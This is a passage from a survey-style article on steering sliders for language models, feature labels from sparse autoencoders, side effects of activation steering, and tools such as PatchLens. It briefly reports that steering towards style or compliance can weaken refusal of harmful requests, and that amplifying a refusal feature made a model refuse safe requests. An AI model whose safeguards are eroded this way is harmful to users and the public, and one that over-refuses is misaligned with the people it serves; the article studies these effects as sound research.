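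Sequential adaptive steering reduces this overlap by training the probes one after another. The first probe learns from ordinary activations. Each later probe learns from a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the earlier sliders have altered by random amounts. These random changes carry no information about the new trait, so the probe classifies best when it doesn't rely on the directions they alter. In the example above, training the enthusiasm probe on activations with random amounts of warmth added would push its direction from (0.6, 0.8) towards (0, 1), which doesn't overlap with warmth.

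Hoppe and colleagues tested this by trying to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. The model answered a personality questionnaire with short sentences about itself, and GPT-4 scored them from 1 to 5.

| Method | Perplexity | Extraversion (aim: higher) | Neuroticism (aim: higher) | Agreeableness (aim: lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
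| Probes trained separately | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Sequential adaptive steering | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |
| Layers chosen at random | 14.79 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

With separately trained probes, perplexity nearly tripled and the personality hardly changed. Sequential training moved all three traits much further and raised perplexity less, by 46%, just under the 50% that the researchers treat as the limit. When the researchers chose layers at random, extraversion fell below its starting point, so its slider would have worked in reverse.

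The questionnaire measures how the model describes itself in sentences of under 15 words, which is weak evidence of how it would treat a person over a long conversation. The remedy is also hard to combine with sliders that users create, because Hoppe and colleagues trained each probe on about 10,000 examples, and changing an early slider would mean retraining all the later ones. DimSteer adds its sliders' directions together. The automatic ones are at right angles to one another, but a custom one may overlap with any of them.

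Even with sequential training, each slider's safe range shrinks as more sliders are used together. A panel of eight would therefore mislead users if it offered the full scale on all eight at once. Hoppe and colleagues did not test their sliders with users.

### Sliders that leave the activations alone

The same kind of slider can work by changing the prompt. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) reports a study of 60 people who adjusted the personality of a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. They used eight sliders, each with five positions, for qualities such as decency, vibrancy, neuroticism and "serviceability", or helpfulness. With every message, the system added the current slider values and a written definition of each position to the model's instructions. The system could not read or change GPT-4.1's activations because they are not available to outsiders.

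Each participant had three conversations, about a stressful deadline, a nightmare involving a giant talking sandwich, and a difficult team project. They set all eight sliders first and could then change one after each reply. Many ended up giving the model a different personality in each conversation, but helpfulness was high in all three. The researchers suggest that designers should guarantee qualities such as helpfulness and decency and let users adjust the rest.

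Participants' trust averaged 3.57 out of 5 before the study and 3.85 afterwards (p < .001). The sliders may not have caused the increase, since the study had no comparison group without them. Also, the first questionnaire asked about AI in general and the second about this chatbot, so participants may have trusted a pleasant GPT-4.1 chatbot more than AI as a whole.

A quarter of the participants said the sliders made little difference. Some couldn't notice the effect of moving a slider one or two positions, and one found it hard to imagine the combined effect of all the sliders. Activation sliders have similar problems, although their designers can make the steps larger until the effect is visible.

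Wampfler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences*, built physical sliders for a digital Albert Einstein that visitors could talk to at two conferences. One call to a language model writes Einstein's answer, and another rewrites it to match the five personality sliders. The rewriting takes about one second, so a slider based on prompts can be fast enough for conversation. Comparing this time with DimSteer's 14.9 seconds is not a fair test of prompting against steering, because Einstein's answers are only about 30 words long and come from a commercial service. Visitors held 635 conversations, but the researchers did not test what the sliders contributed.

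A third kind of slider changes the probabilities of the model's possible next tokens, rather than its activations or the prompt alone. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets users turn phrases in their own prompts into controls. In "Write a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs", "funny" becomes a slider and "3 paragraphs" a counter. While the model writes, the system adjusts these probabilities according to the position of each control. Users can also point at a control to highlight the parts of the text it influenced.

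In a study, 12 participants achieved their intended results more precisely with these controls than with prompting alone, and rated the controls as more controllable and more transparent. Neither study of activation sliders reports such a clear gain in perceived control. Zhang and colleagues also found that their method gave stronger and better-calibrated control than writing an intensity into the prompt, such as 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. How a slider works can therefore affect its results, but that comparison did not include activation steering.

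### The slider or the steering?

The studies of Steerable Chatbots and DimSteer both compared a slider that steers activations with a text box that does not. Participants with sliders therefore had several advantages at once: they could drag instead of typing, labels on the screen suggested what to change, and steering carried out the change. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that their results do not show how much of the benefit comes from their way of finding sliders and how much from having sliders at all.

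The clearest benefit in either study is reduced effort, which can be explained without reference to the model's activations. A slider marked "Formality" saves users from having to work out that the text is too casual and put this into words. A slider that secretly added "make this more formal" to the prompt would save them just as much effort. It would also be just as good at helping them recognise a change they hadn't thought of, because that depends on the labels.

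The tests without users are better evidence about steering itself. Bo and colleagues' tests on five models kept the questions the same and changed only the steering strength, so steering must have caused the change in the replies. These tests show that the method works on small models, within limits. They don't show that users get more from steering than from a prompt with the same setting.

Activations may be more distinctively useful for finding sliders than for moving them. DimSteer's analysis of activations matched people's requests about twice as well as the same analysis of text. But finding a slider and moving it are separate steps, so a system could find "Dissonance" in the activations of 30 drafts and then ask the model in plain words for more dissonance. This might also reduce the side effects that participants noticed. People found Luna's suggestions about as useful, so a designer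 might even be able to skip the 30 drafts.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give people sliders that look the same and have the same labels, and vary only what the sliders do. In one group the slider would steer the activations, in another it would insert a number into the prompt, and in a third it would only make the model write the text again. The third group matters because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so someone who moves that slider will still get a different draft and may well conclude that the slider worked.

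## Whether a labelled control does what its label says

Someone who moves a slider marked "Formality" has to trust the label. In the systems described so far, a designer usually chose a trait and then built a direction for it, though DimSteer had a language model look at drafts and name the directions. Sparse autoencoders can supply far more controls, because they find millions of directions without anyone choosing the traits in advance. But each direction then needs a label, which usually describes the texts that activate it and may not describe what happens when someone turns it up.

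### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a language model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. For feature number i, the encoder computes

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

and the decoder computes

rebuilt x = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

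Here eᵢ is the list of weights that reads the feature, bᵢ and c are constants, and dᵢ is the direction that the feature adds. The encoder replaces negative values with zero, which switches a feature off. If every dᵢ has length 1, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the balance between the two.

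Suppose the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, and also equals 5 times the third. The feature values add up to 7 with two active features and 5 with one, so training favours the version with one. If activations like (3, 4) occur mostly in texts about bridges, the third direction becomes a bridge feature.

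Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the active features together accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

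To steer with a feature, researchers replace its value fᵢ with a chosen value t and leave the others alone. Only one term of the decoder's sum changes, so if they also keep whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, the result is

new x = x + (t − fᵢ)dᵢ

This is ordinary activation steering with dᵢ as the direction. A feature's gauge uses eᵢ and its control uses dᵢ, and the two lists of weights can differ.

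### From the strongest examples to a label

To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and summarise what they have in common, usually with a language model's help. For one feature in the largest dictionary, almost all of these texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 passages fitted that description, and all the passages that activated the feature strongly fitted it well. The feature activated more weakly on passages about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

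It is harder to check the reverse, whether the feature responds whenever a text fits its label. A later copy of the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), acknowledges that the researchers had no rigorous way to measure this at scale. As a basic test, they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active each time.

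In May 2024, Anthropic let the public try a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day, and if asked what it looked like, it was likely to say it looked like the bridge.

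The demonstration showed that a feature can have the effect its label suggests, but only at an extreme setting. In the experiments behind it, Templeton and colleagues set the feature to ten times its maximum activation. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical blog post, argues that this choice helps to hide how poorly the label fits weaker activations. It notes that, by Anthropic's own rating, the median text that activates the feature is "irrelevant" to the bridge. It compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is accurate only in extreme cases. People using a slider would mostly choose moderate settings, and neither the strongest examples nor the demonstration is much of a guide to what those settings do.

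The post also reports a search for 22 safety-related features from the smallest dictionary in the list of features published for the largest. Only seven turned up in some related form, though a commenter objected that the list was probably incomplete. If features really can be present in one dictionary and missing from another, a company that retrains its autoencoder may have to withdraw some of its sliders.

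### When a feature is active and what it does

Anthropic tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that some labels were poor guides to a feature's effect (*Evaluating feature steering*, 2024). Raising the feature "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10%, though most people would expect a slider with that name to lower it. The same change also increased the age bias score by 13%. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9%.

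Other features behaved as their names suggest. "Multiple perspectives and balance" reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. Anthropic attributed the failures to identifying features by the contexts that activate them, which need not match the features' effects. A feature that is active in discussions of gender bias may make the model dwell on gender, which can increase the bias measured by a test.

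Many features may have no effect that a short label could describe. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used model weights to work out which words each feature makes more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent set of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen", though the exact share depends on the cut-offs the researchers chose. Other features may affect the model's internal processing, for example by changing which earlier words the next layer attends to. A language model given the text that activates these features most strongly will still produce labels for them.

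In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which detect a pattern in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes, and find that few features are good at both. One input feature in Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary". At a medium setting, it produced an ordinary sentence about a teacher. At a high setting, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". An output feature for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair at its best setting, but it also caused repetition when the researchers set it too high.

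Arad and colleagues looked for output features by giving the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and turning one feature up strongly. They then checked how likely the model became to continue with the words that the feature's decoder direction promotes. The test takes one run of the model per feature. When they kept only the features that scored highest on it, related words appeared about twice as often in steered text. Even a mild cut-off removed about 60% of the features, so a company that applied this test would end up with a much shorter list of sliders. The test also works best for concepts with their own vocabulary, such as hair, and less well for concepts like tact, which can't be reduced to a short list of words.

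### Testing a label at more than one setting

Researchers often check a label by turning one feature up to one typical strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows how much this can miss. The usual check fills in only one cell of the paper's grid. The columns are steering strengths, including negative ones. The rows are what the researchers steer: a single feature, several features together, or a random direction that disturbs the activations by a similar amount.

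One feature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model wrote things like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 12 replies to each question at each strength setting of the feature.

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
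|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Replies that a standard check flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

A user who moved a "disclaimers" slider to the right would have got fewer disclaimers. At +500, the model instead tended to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". The label describes the model's normal behaviour around zero, but moving further in the same direction produces different behaviour.

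The second row of the table is misleadingly reassuring. The standard check looks for very short replies and for a word or character repeated many times in a row. It flagged nothing at +500, but only 12 of the 96 replies had no repeated phrases and a normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. Much of the apparent personality change was therefore the model repeating itself.

A cleaner example comes from a Gemma-2-2B feature whose label combined AI disclaimers with comparisons to humans. Turning it down to −200 reduced the share of replies with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as one would expect from the label. It also raised the share of replies in which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, which nobody could have predicted from the label. Nearly 89% of these replies passed the stricter check, so most were still fluent.

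It isn't clear how common such switches are. The researchers screened 50 features on Qwen and found no other coherent case, but Qwen's text had usually deteriorated by the strengths where its style changed, so the screen had little chance of finding one. The models are also small, and two of the three autoencoders came from a model's base version rather than the chat version under study.

The grid's other rows matter for anyone using several sliders. On Gemma, turning up one feature to +200 broke none of the replies to practical requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup. Turning up three features together, each to +200, broke 58.3% of them. Random directions of the same overall size broke only 1.7%, so the damage depended on the particular combination of features, not just the size of the push. Hoppe and colleagues found that sliders can weaken one another. The Gemma results suggest that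 a panel of sliders could also fail even if each slider passes its own test.

### Features, simpler directions and plain instructions

AxBench is the best-known comparison of steering with simply telling the model what to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma 2's features and tried to make two Gemma 2 models include each concept in their answers to ordinary requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it answered the request and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

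score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a method can't score well by inserting the concept into nonsense. For each concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the requests and tested it on the other half.

They also tested how well each method detects the concept in a text. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

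| Method | Detecting the concept | Producing the concept (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Features, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Features, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Features chosen with labelled examples were much better at detection but no better at steering. The TalkTuner team had found a mild form of this problem, as their best reading probes were not the best for steering. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering. It came closest to matching fine-tuning, which changes how the model processes text.

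Prompting scored highest, and its lead was greater on the larger model. It scored about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma model, roughly the same as fine-tuning, and about 1.07 on the larger one, where no steering method exceeded 0.63.

Later work has improved on the low scores for features. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on the larger Gemma and scored 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. They credit this two- to threefold improvement to their choice of output features, but that explains only part of it. Their features scored 0.293 and 0.387 without filtering, so selecting output features raised the scores by about 86% and 21%.

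In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and matched each feature to the tag whose posts activated it most selectively. The best-matched features performed about as well as LoRA. They also filtered features by their effect on output, using Arad and colleagues' score, but dropping that filter made little difference. A label based on when a feature is active can therefore be a good guide to its effect, if people have tagged the texts and the designer keeps only the clearest matches. However, the tags were concrete topics, so the result may not hold for traits such as empathy.

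Neither improvement matched prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, because companies train these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable in a study of how models work, but in a product this training is a reason to use prompting, since users want whichever method works best. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe steering with features as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared prompting with a feature-steering tool from the company Goodfire and also found serious problems with the coherence of steered text.

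AxBench is an imperfect test of sliders. It tests whether a concept appears in an answer at all, whereas a slider should produce a little more or a little less of it. Many of its concepts come from labels that describe single words. Both of its models date from 2024, although prompting had a greater advantage over steering on the larger one, which gives no reason to expect steering to compare better on newer models.

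### One setting, different requests

A slider that works on average can still fail on a particular request. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measured how much steering strengthened a model's preference for the intended answer on many sets of test questions. The average effect was positive, but steering moved the model away from the intended answer on 29 to 43% of the questions, depending on the type of prompt used to build the steering vector.

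An average effect can easily hide requests on which a control does the opposite of what its label says. If a slider shifts the model's preference by +3 on 60% of requests and by −1 on the other 40%, the average is +1.4, and the slider would appear to work on a chart of average effects.

How often steering backfires depends heavily on the behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the share of questions on which steering moved the model's answer the wrong way ranged from 3% on one question set to 50% on another. Designers can partly predict this from the training examples. Each pair of examples gives a difference in activations, and the 2025 study found that steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. A company could use this to drop the worst sliders before users see them.

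Recent evidence suggests that a slider labelled "accuracy" would not reliably make a model more accurate. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict when two small Gemma 3 models will get a multiple-choice question wrong. They found many, though some responded mainly to the format, such as which letter marked the correct answer. After removing these, they changed the value of each remaining feature to see whether the model's answer improved. The changes affected the model's preferences more than changes to random features did, but they rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. The same change could also help or hurt depending on the layout of the prompt or the order of the answers, even when the meaning was the same. Such features might still be useful for warning users about likely errors.

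### What else changes

Goyal and Daumé distinguish several things that steering should preserve, including general quality (such as fluency and unrelated abilities) and behaviour closely related to the target. The related behaviour should also hold under unfamiliar conditions. For example, a slider that makes a chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests should not make it help with dangerous ones, however the user words them.

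The general quality of a model's answers falls as steering gets stronger. In AxBench, stronger steering made answers less relevant to the request with every steering method. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) amplified a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model then refused more safe requests, and its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning fell, even though it refused none of the test questions. Steering an unrelated feature lowered the scores by a similar amount, so some of the harm seems to come from changing the activations at all, whichever feature is steered.

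*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough map of side effects so far. It covers 67 behaviours in three open models (two versions of Gemma 3 and one of Qwen2.5). For each behaviour they could steer, the researchers found the range of steering strengths that left the text intact, then generated replies at five strengths within that range. The 96 prompts included coding problems, angry customers and borderline-harmful requests. Each model produced about 128,000 replies, and another language model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

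Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range, and the largest, in the smaller Gemma, were more than one point. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007. Steering "initiative" in the smaller Gemma affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

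A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in these effects. It ranges from terse replies to replies in which the model explains more, takes more initiative and breaks tasks into steps. A user who asks for more of almost any helpful quality may therefore also get a more elaborate reply. Length alone explains at most 19% of the side effects, so shortening the replies would not remove most of them.

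Two controls can also have opposite effects on each other. In the smaller Gemma, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Overlap between directions, as in the earlier example of warmth and enthusiasm, can't produce this, because the overlap is the same whichever direction the user moves. The similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the side effects.

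Ong and colleagues found no positive relationship between a direction's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. This undermines a common safety check, in which some designers treat low similarity as a sign that a new slider won't affect safety. Ong and colleagues also cite earlier findings that steering towards an output style, or towards compliance with harmless requests, can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Someone who only wants a more relaxed tone could therefore make a chatbot easier to misuse without knowing it.

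Even an improved score on the target behaviour can be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in models that had only been pretrained. In fine-tuned models, which include most chatbots, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes, and the overall score did not show the difference.

A language model scored the behaviours in Ong and colleagues' study, and human raters who didn't know the settings reproduced its ordering for only four of the fifteen main behaviours they checked. Some of the smaller side effects may be too subtle for people to notice, or may not exist outside the model's scores. The study also doesn't compare these controls with prompting, which might do just as badly. In a preliminary comparison from Anthropic's 2024 tests, prompts about immigration and abortion had side effects comparable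 to those of features.

### Protecting someone who can't see the side effects

A person moving a slider sees one reply at a time, on a subject they chose. DimSteer's users suspected that its sliders changed more than their labels described, but they could judge only the drafts they saw. Designers have proposed or built several kinds of protection, which catch different problems.

The most natural way to check a labelled control is to preview its effect. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool for turning features up or down in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Six of the eight based their trust mainly on how the model responded, not on whether the explanation sounded plausible, which is sensible when labels mislead. All eight also corrected the model's mistakes on the test images, sometimes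 without having found the cause. But a correction that works on one image may fail on the next or do harm elsewhere, and participants raised both concerns.

A few successful previews are weak evidence that a slider works as labelled. If a slider backfires on 30% of requests and a user tries it on three unrelated ones, all three will look right about 0.7³ = 34% of the time. A preview of the user's actual request is more useful, because the slider's effect on other requests then hardly matters. Previews therefore suit a tool for revising one text better than a chatbot setting that stays in place for months.

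Comparing drafts with the changes highlighted helps users notice effects they weren't looking for, such as extra length or a switch to "we". It can't reveal a change in behaviour that the writing task doesn't bring out. A birthday message looks the same whether or not the model has become more willing to explain how to break into an account. Ong and colleagues used six kinds of prompt for this reason. Two drafts will also differ by chance, so generating several at each setting would make the slider's effect easier to see, but they would take longer to write and read.

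Labarta and colleagues describe a study by other researchers in which 190 people rated text steered towards six emotions at eight strengths. For most of the emotions, people noticed the intended change, and they also noticed that the text became harder to understand past a certain strength. The study did not test whether they would notice a less obvious change, such as a drop in accuracy.

Limiting the slider's range prevents the worst breakdowns, such as gibberish, but a fluent reply can still change in the wrong way. In Anthropic's 2024 tests, all 29 features had the same safe range, from −5 to 5, within which the model's general knowledge barely suffered. Ong and colleagues later had to find a separate range for each behaviour and model, and all the side effects they measured occurred within ranges where the text was still intact.

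The range is also only as reliable as the test used to set it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen warn that text that recycles its phrases can pass the usual checks for loops and very short replies, as well as measures of how probable the text is. Bo and colleagues set their sliders' limits by perplexity, which is one of these probability measures. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds that a steering strength that maintains a model's scores on one group of tests can still reduce its performance on others.

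Predicting side effects in advance is the newest idea. Ong and colleagues' method needs only ordinary replies, between about 1,300 and 2,000 per model, and no steering. It learns a matrix W that predicts how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later, and a linear probe r for each behaviour. The forecast for steering along v is

predicted side effect = (Wv)·r

A positive result means the behaviour should increase. The method can give different answers for the effect of thoroughness on uncertainty and the effect of uncertainty on thoroughness, which a comparison of directions cannot. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome.

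This method is not accurate enough for a warning label. If a slider carried the note "may make the chatbot less cautious", the chatbot would become more cautious, or not change as predicted, in roughly a quarter to a third of such cases. A simple list of the behaviours that tend to change whatever the designer steers is also better than the method at predicting which side effects will be large. Making the list requires steering experiments, but a company needs to run them only once per model, and users don't have to do anything. The company could then test every new slider on the listed behaviours, and on refusal and factual accuracy even if they aren't listed, because users comparing drafts are least likely to notice changes in those two.

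## Letting non-experts examine how an answer was produced

Gauges and sliders work with traits that a designer or a language model has already chosen and named. Someone who gets a puzzling answer may instead want to know why the model gave that answer rather than another. Researchers investigate this by reading a model's activations at many points, then changing one to see whether the answer changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that lets people with no background in AI research do both. The models run on remote servers, so users can examine open models with up to 405 billion parameters, far larger than those behind TalkTuner or DimSteer.

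### Reading a prediction before it is finished

At its last layer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores to probabilities. The score for a token is u·a, where a is the activation (after some rescaling) and u is that token's list of weights. The logit lens does the same calculation on activations from earlier layers, which shows what the prediction would be if processing stopped at each of those layers.

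Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, "Paris" with the weights (1, 0) and "Rome" with (0, 1). An activation of (3, 4) at layer 10 gives them scores of 3 and 4, which makes "Rome" about 73% likely. If later layers add (2, 0), the activation becomes (5, 4), and now "Paris" is about 73% likely. Someone who looked only at layer 10 would have expected the model to favor "Rome".

PatchLens shows the results as a grid, with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows its top-ranked token, and clicking the cell opens a longer list. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the list for "Tower" at layer 20 has "France" first and "Paris" third.

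As with a probe, finding information about France in the activation doesn't show that the model uses it to answer. Later layers may overwrite it, as in the example above. They may also depend on information that doesn't correspond to any of the top-ranked words.

### Moving Paris into the Colosseum

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. It needs two prompts that differ as little as possible but lead to different answers. For example, Llama-3.1-70B completes the Eiffel Tower prompt with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome".

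PatchLens runs both prompts and displays both grids. The user then drags the layer-20 cell for "Tower" onto the layer-20 cell for "um", the last piece of "Colosseum". The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the system replaces the layer-20 activation for "um" with the one for "Tower" from the Eiffel Tower prompt. In the later layers, attention carries information from the altered position to the end of the prompt, and the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

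Unlike steering, patching swaps in a complete activation that the model produced, so it needs no direction, label or strength. But because the whole activation moves at once, the swap doesn't show which part of it changed the answer. The top-ranked word in the moved cell was "France", yet the answer became "Paris", so the words on the grid only roughly indicate how moving a cell will change the answer.

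The experiment shows that this activation was enough to produce "Paris" in this prompt, but not that the model keeps the information only there or that the same cell matters for other landmarks. Researchers test those possibilities by repeating the swap across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts, whereas PatchLens deliberately allows only one cell at a time. A failed swap is even harder to interpret. If the answer had stayed "Rome", the relevant information might have been elsewhere, but a beginner couldn't rule out a badly chosen pair of prompts or a broken tool.

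Both techniques work best when the answer is a single predictable token, and most ordinary text doesn't fit that condition. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot advised them to see a lawyer would first have to reduce the question to a choice between two words, and the explanation would cover only that choice.

### What thirteen philosophy students found

Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students used logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B in a programming notebook, then explored their own questions. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of potentially interesting behaviour.

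One student gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". If "steward" was the first piece of "stewardess", this could be a gender stereotype that appeared inside the model and never reached the answer. But "steward" on its own is the masculine word, and it may have ranked highly only because pilots and stewards appear in the same texts. Separating these explanations would require testing many occupations, with the pairs in both orders, and counting the results. The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions".

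Another student wrote many variants of a prompt but then had too many graphs to read. AI agents might take over this repetitive work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes agents that design their own pairs of prompts and run logit lens and activation patching. A user would then have to trust the agent's summary. Several students already said they trusted logit lens because of the instructors, not because of anything in its output.

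Several students also asked for a way to test whether the model used what they had found, which is why PatchLens includes patching.

### A comparison with Transformer Explainer

The main study compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching tool that runs GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in the user's browser. Users can type their own text and change some settings, and *Transformer Explainer* (2024) presents the tool as a way to show non-experts how data flows through a model. The tool explains a model's parts, while PatchLens focuses on how one prediction forms. Transformer Explainer was a demanding comparison because, in its own user study, people who used it answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who used blog posts or videos.

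Lincroft and colleagues recruited 61 people online with no formal background in AI and assigned each at random to one of the tools. Afterwards, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
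| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| Reported trouble with the controls | 35% | 10% |
| Reported trouble with jargon or missing background | 10% | 45% |

PatchLens users answered 1.22 fewer questions correctly on average than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. The interval includes zero, so the two tools may have taught equally well, but it also includes a gap of more than two questions in favour of Transformer Explainer, which would matter to a teacher. Showing that the tools are about equal would require an interval that lies entirely within a small margin, such as half a question either way. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, so narrowing this one to half a question on each side of the estimate would take roughly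 (1.56/0.5)² ≈ 10 times as many people, or about 600.

The study can't show how much either group learned, because everyone used one of the tools and nobody took the test beforehand. PatchLens users may still have learned something from it. A large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely, though, since the interval extends only about a third of a question in its favor. One question used the word "weights", which Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens tutorial doesn't. Without that question, the gap falls to 0.91.

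The test also did not measure the skill that PatchLens is meant to support, which is working out why a model gave a particular answer. Its questions had to be fair to both groups, so they covered general facts, such as that a model predicts one token at a time and that a confident answer may be wrong. Participants did rate whether they could explain why a model produced one response and not another. That rating rose for more people with PatchLens than with Transformer Explainer, but the difference was again too uncertain to interpret.

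The clearest difference was that PatchLens users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, while the Transformer Explainer group wrote one. The design partly explains this, because PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests that users try their own. Many of the new prompts reused a question from the tutorial with different content. For instance, after an exercise showing that the model has only the information in the prompt, one person asked it for their mother's name, which they claimed to have mentioned the day before. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people explore more when a tool has shown them what kind of question to ask.

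PatchLens users also reported lower mental demand (p = .009), although both groups found the work demanding. Ten of the 32 rated the demand below 7, compared with two of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. Usability, engagement and ease of following the explanations didn't clearly differ between the tools, and both scored below the usual benchmark for acceptable usability. The lower demand might come from PatchLens's design or from its tutorial, which covered less technical material.

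### Mapping the steps behind one answer

Circuit tracing attempts to map the main steps behind an answer all at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a smaller model with 18 layers. They trained a second network that resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from a small number of active features. For one prompt, with the attention patterns held fixed, the input to each feature is then a simple sum:

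input = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here each a is the activation of an earlier feature and each w is the strength of its connection. Each term becomes an arrow in a graph. If a basketball feature receives 3 from a "Michael Jordan" feature, 1 from a "sport" feature and −0.5 from a third, its input is 3.5, mostly from the "Michael Jordan" feature.

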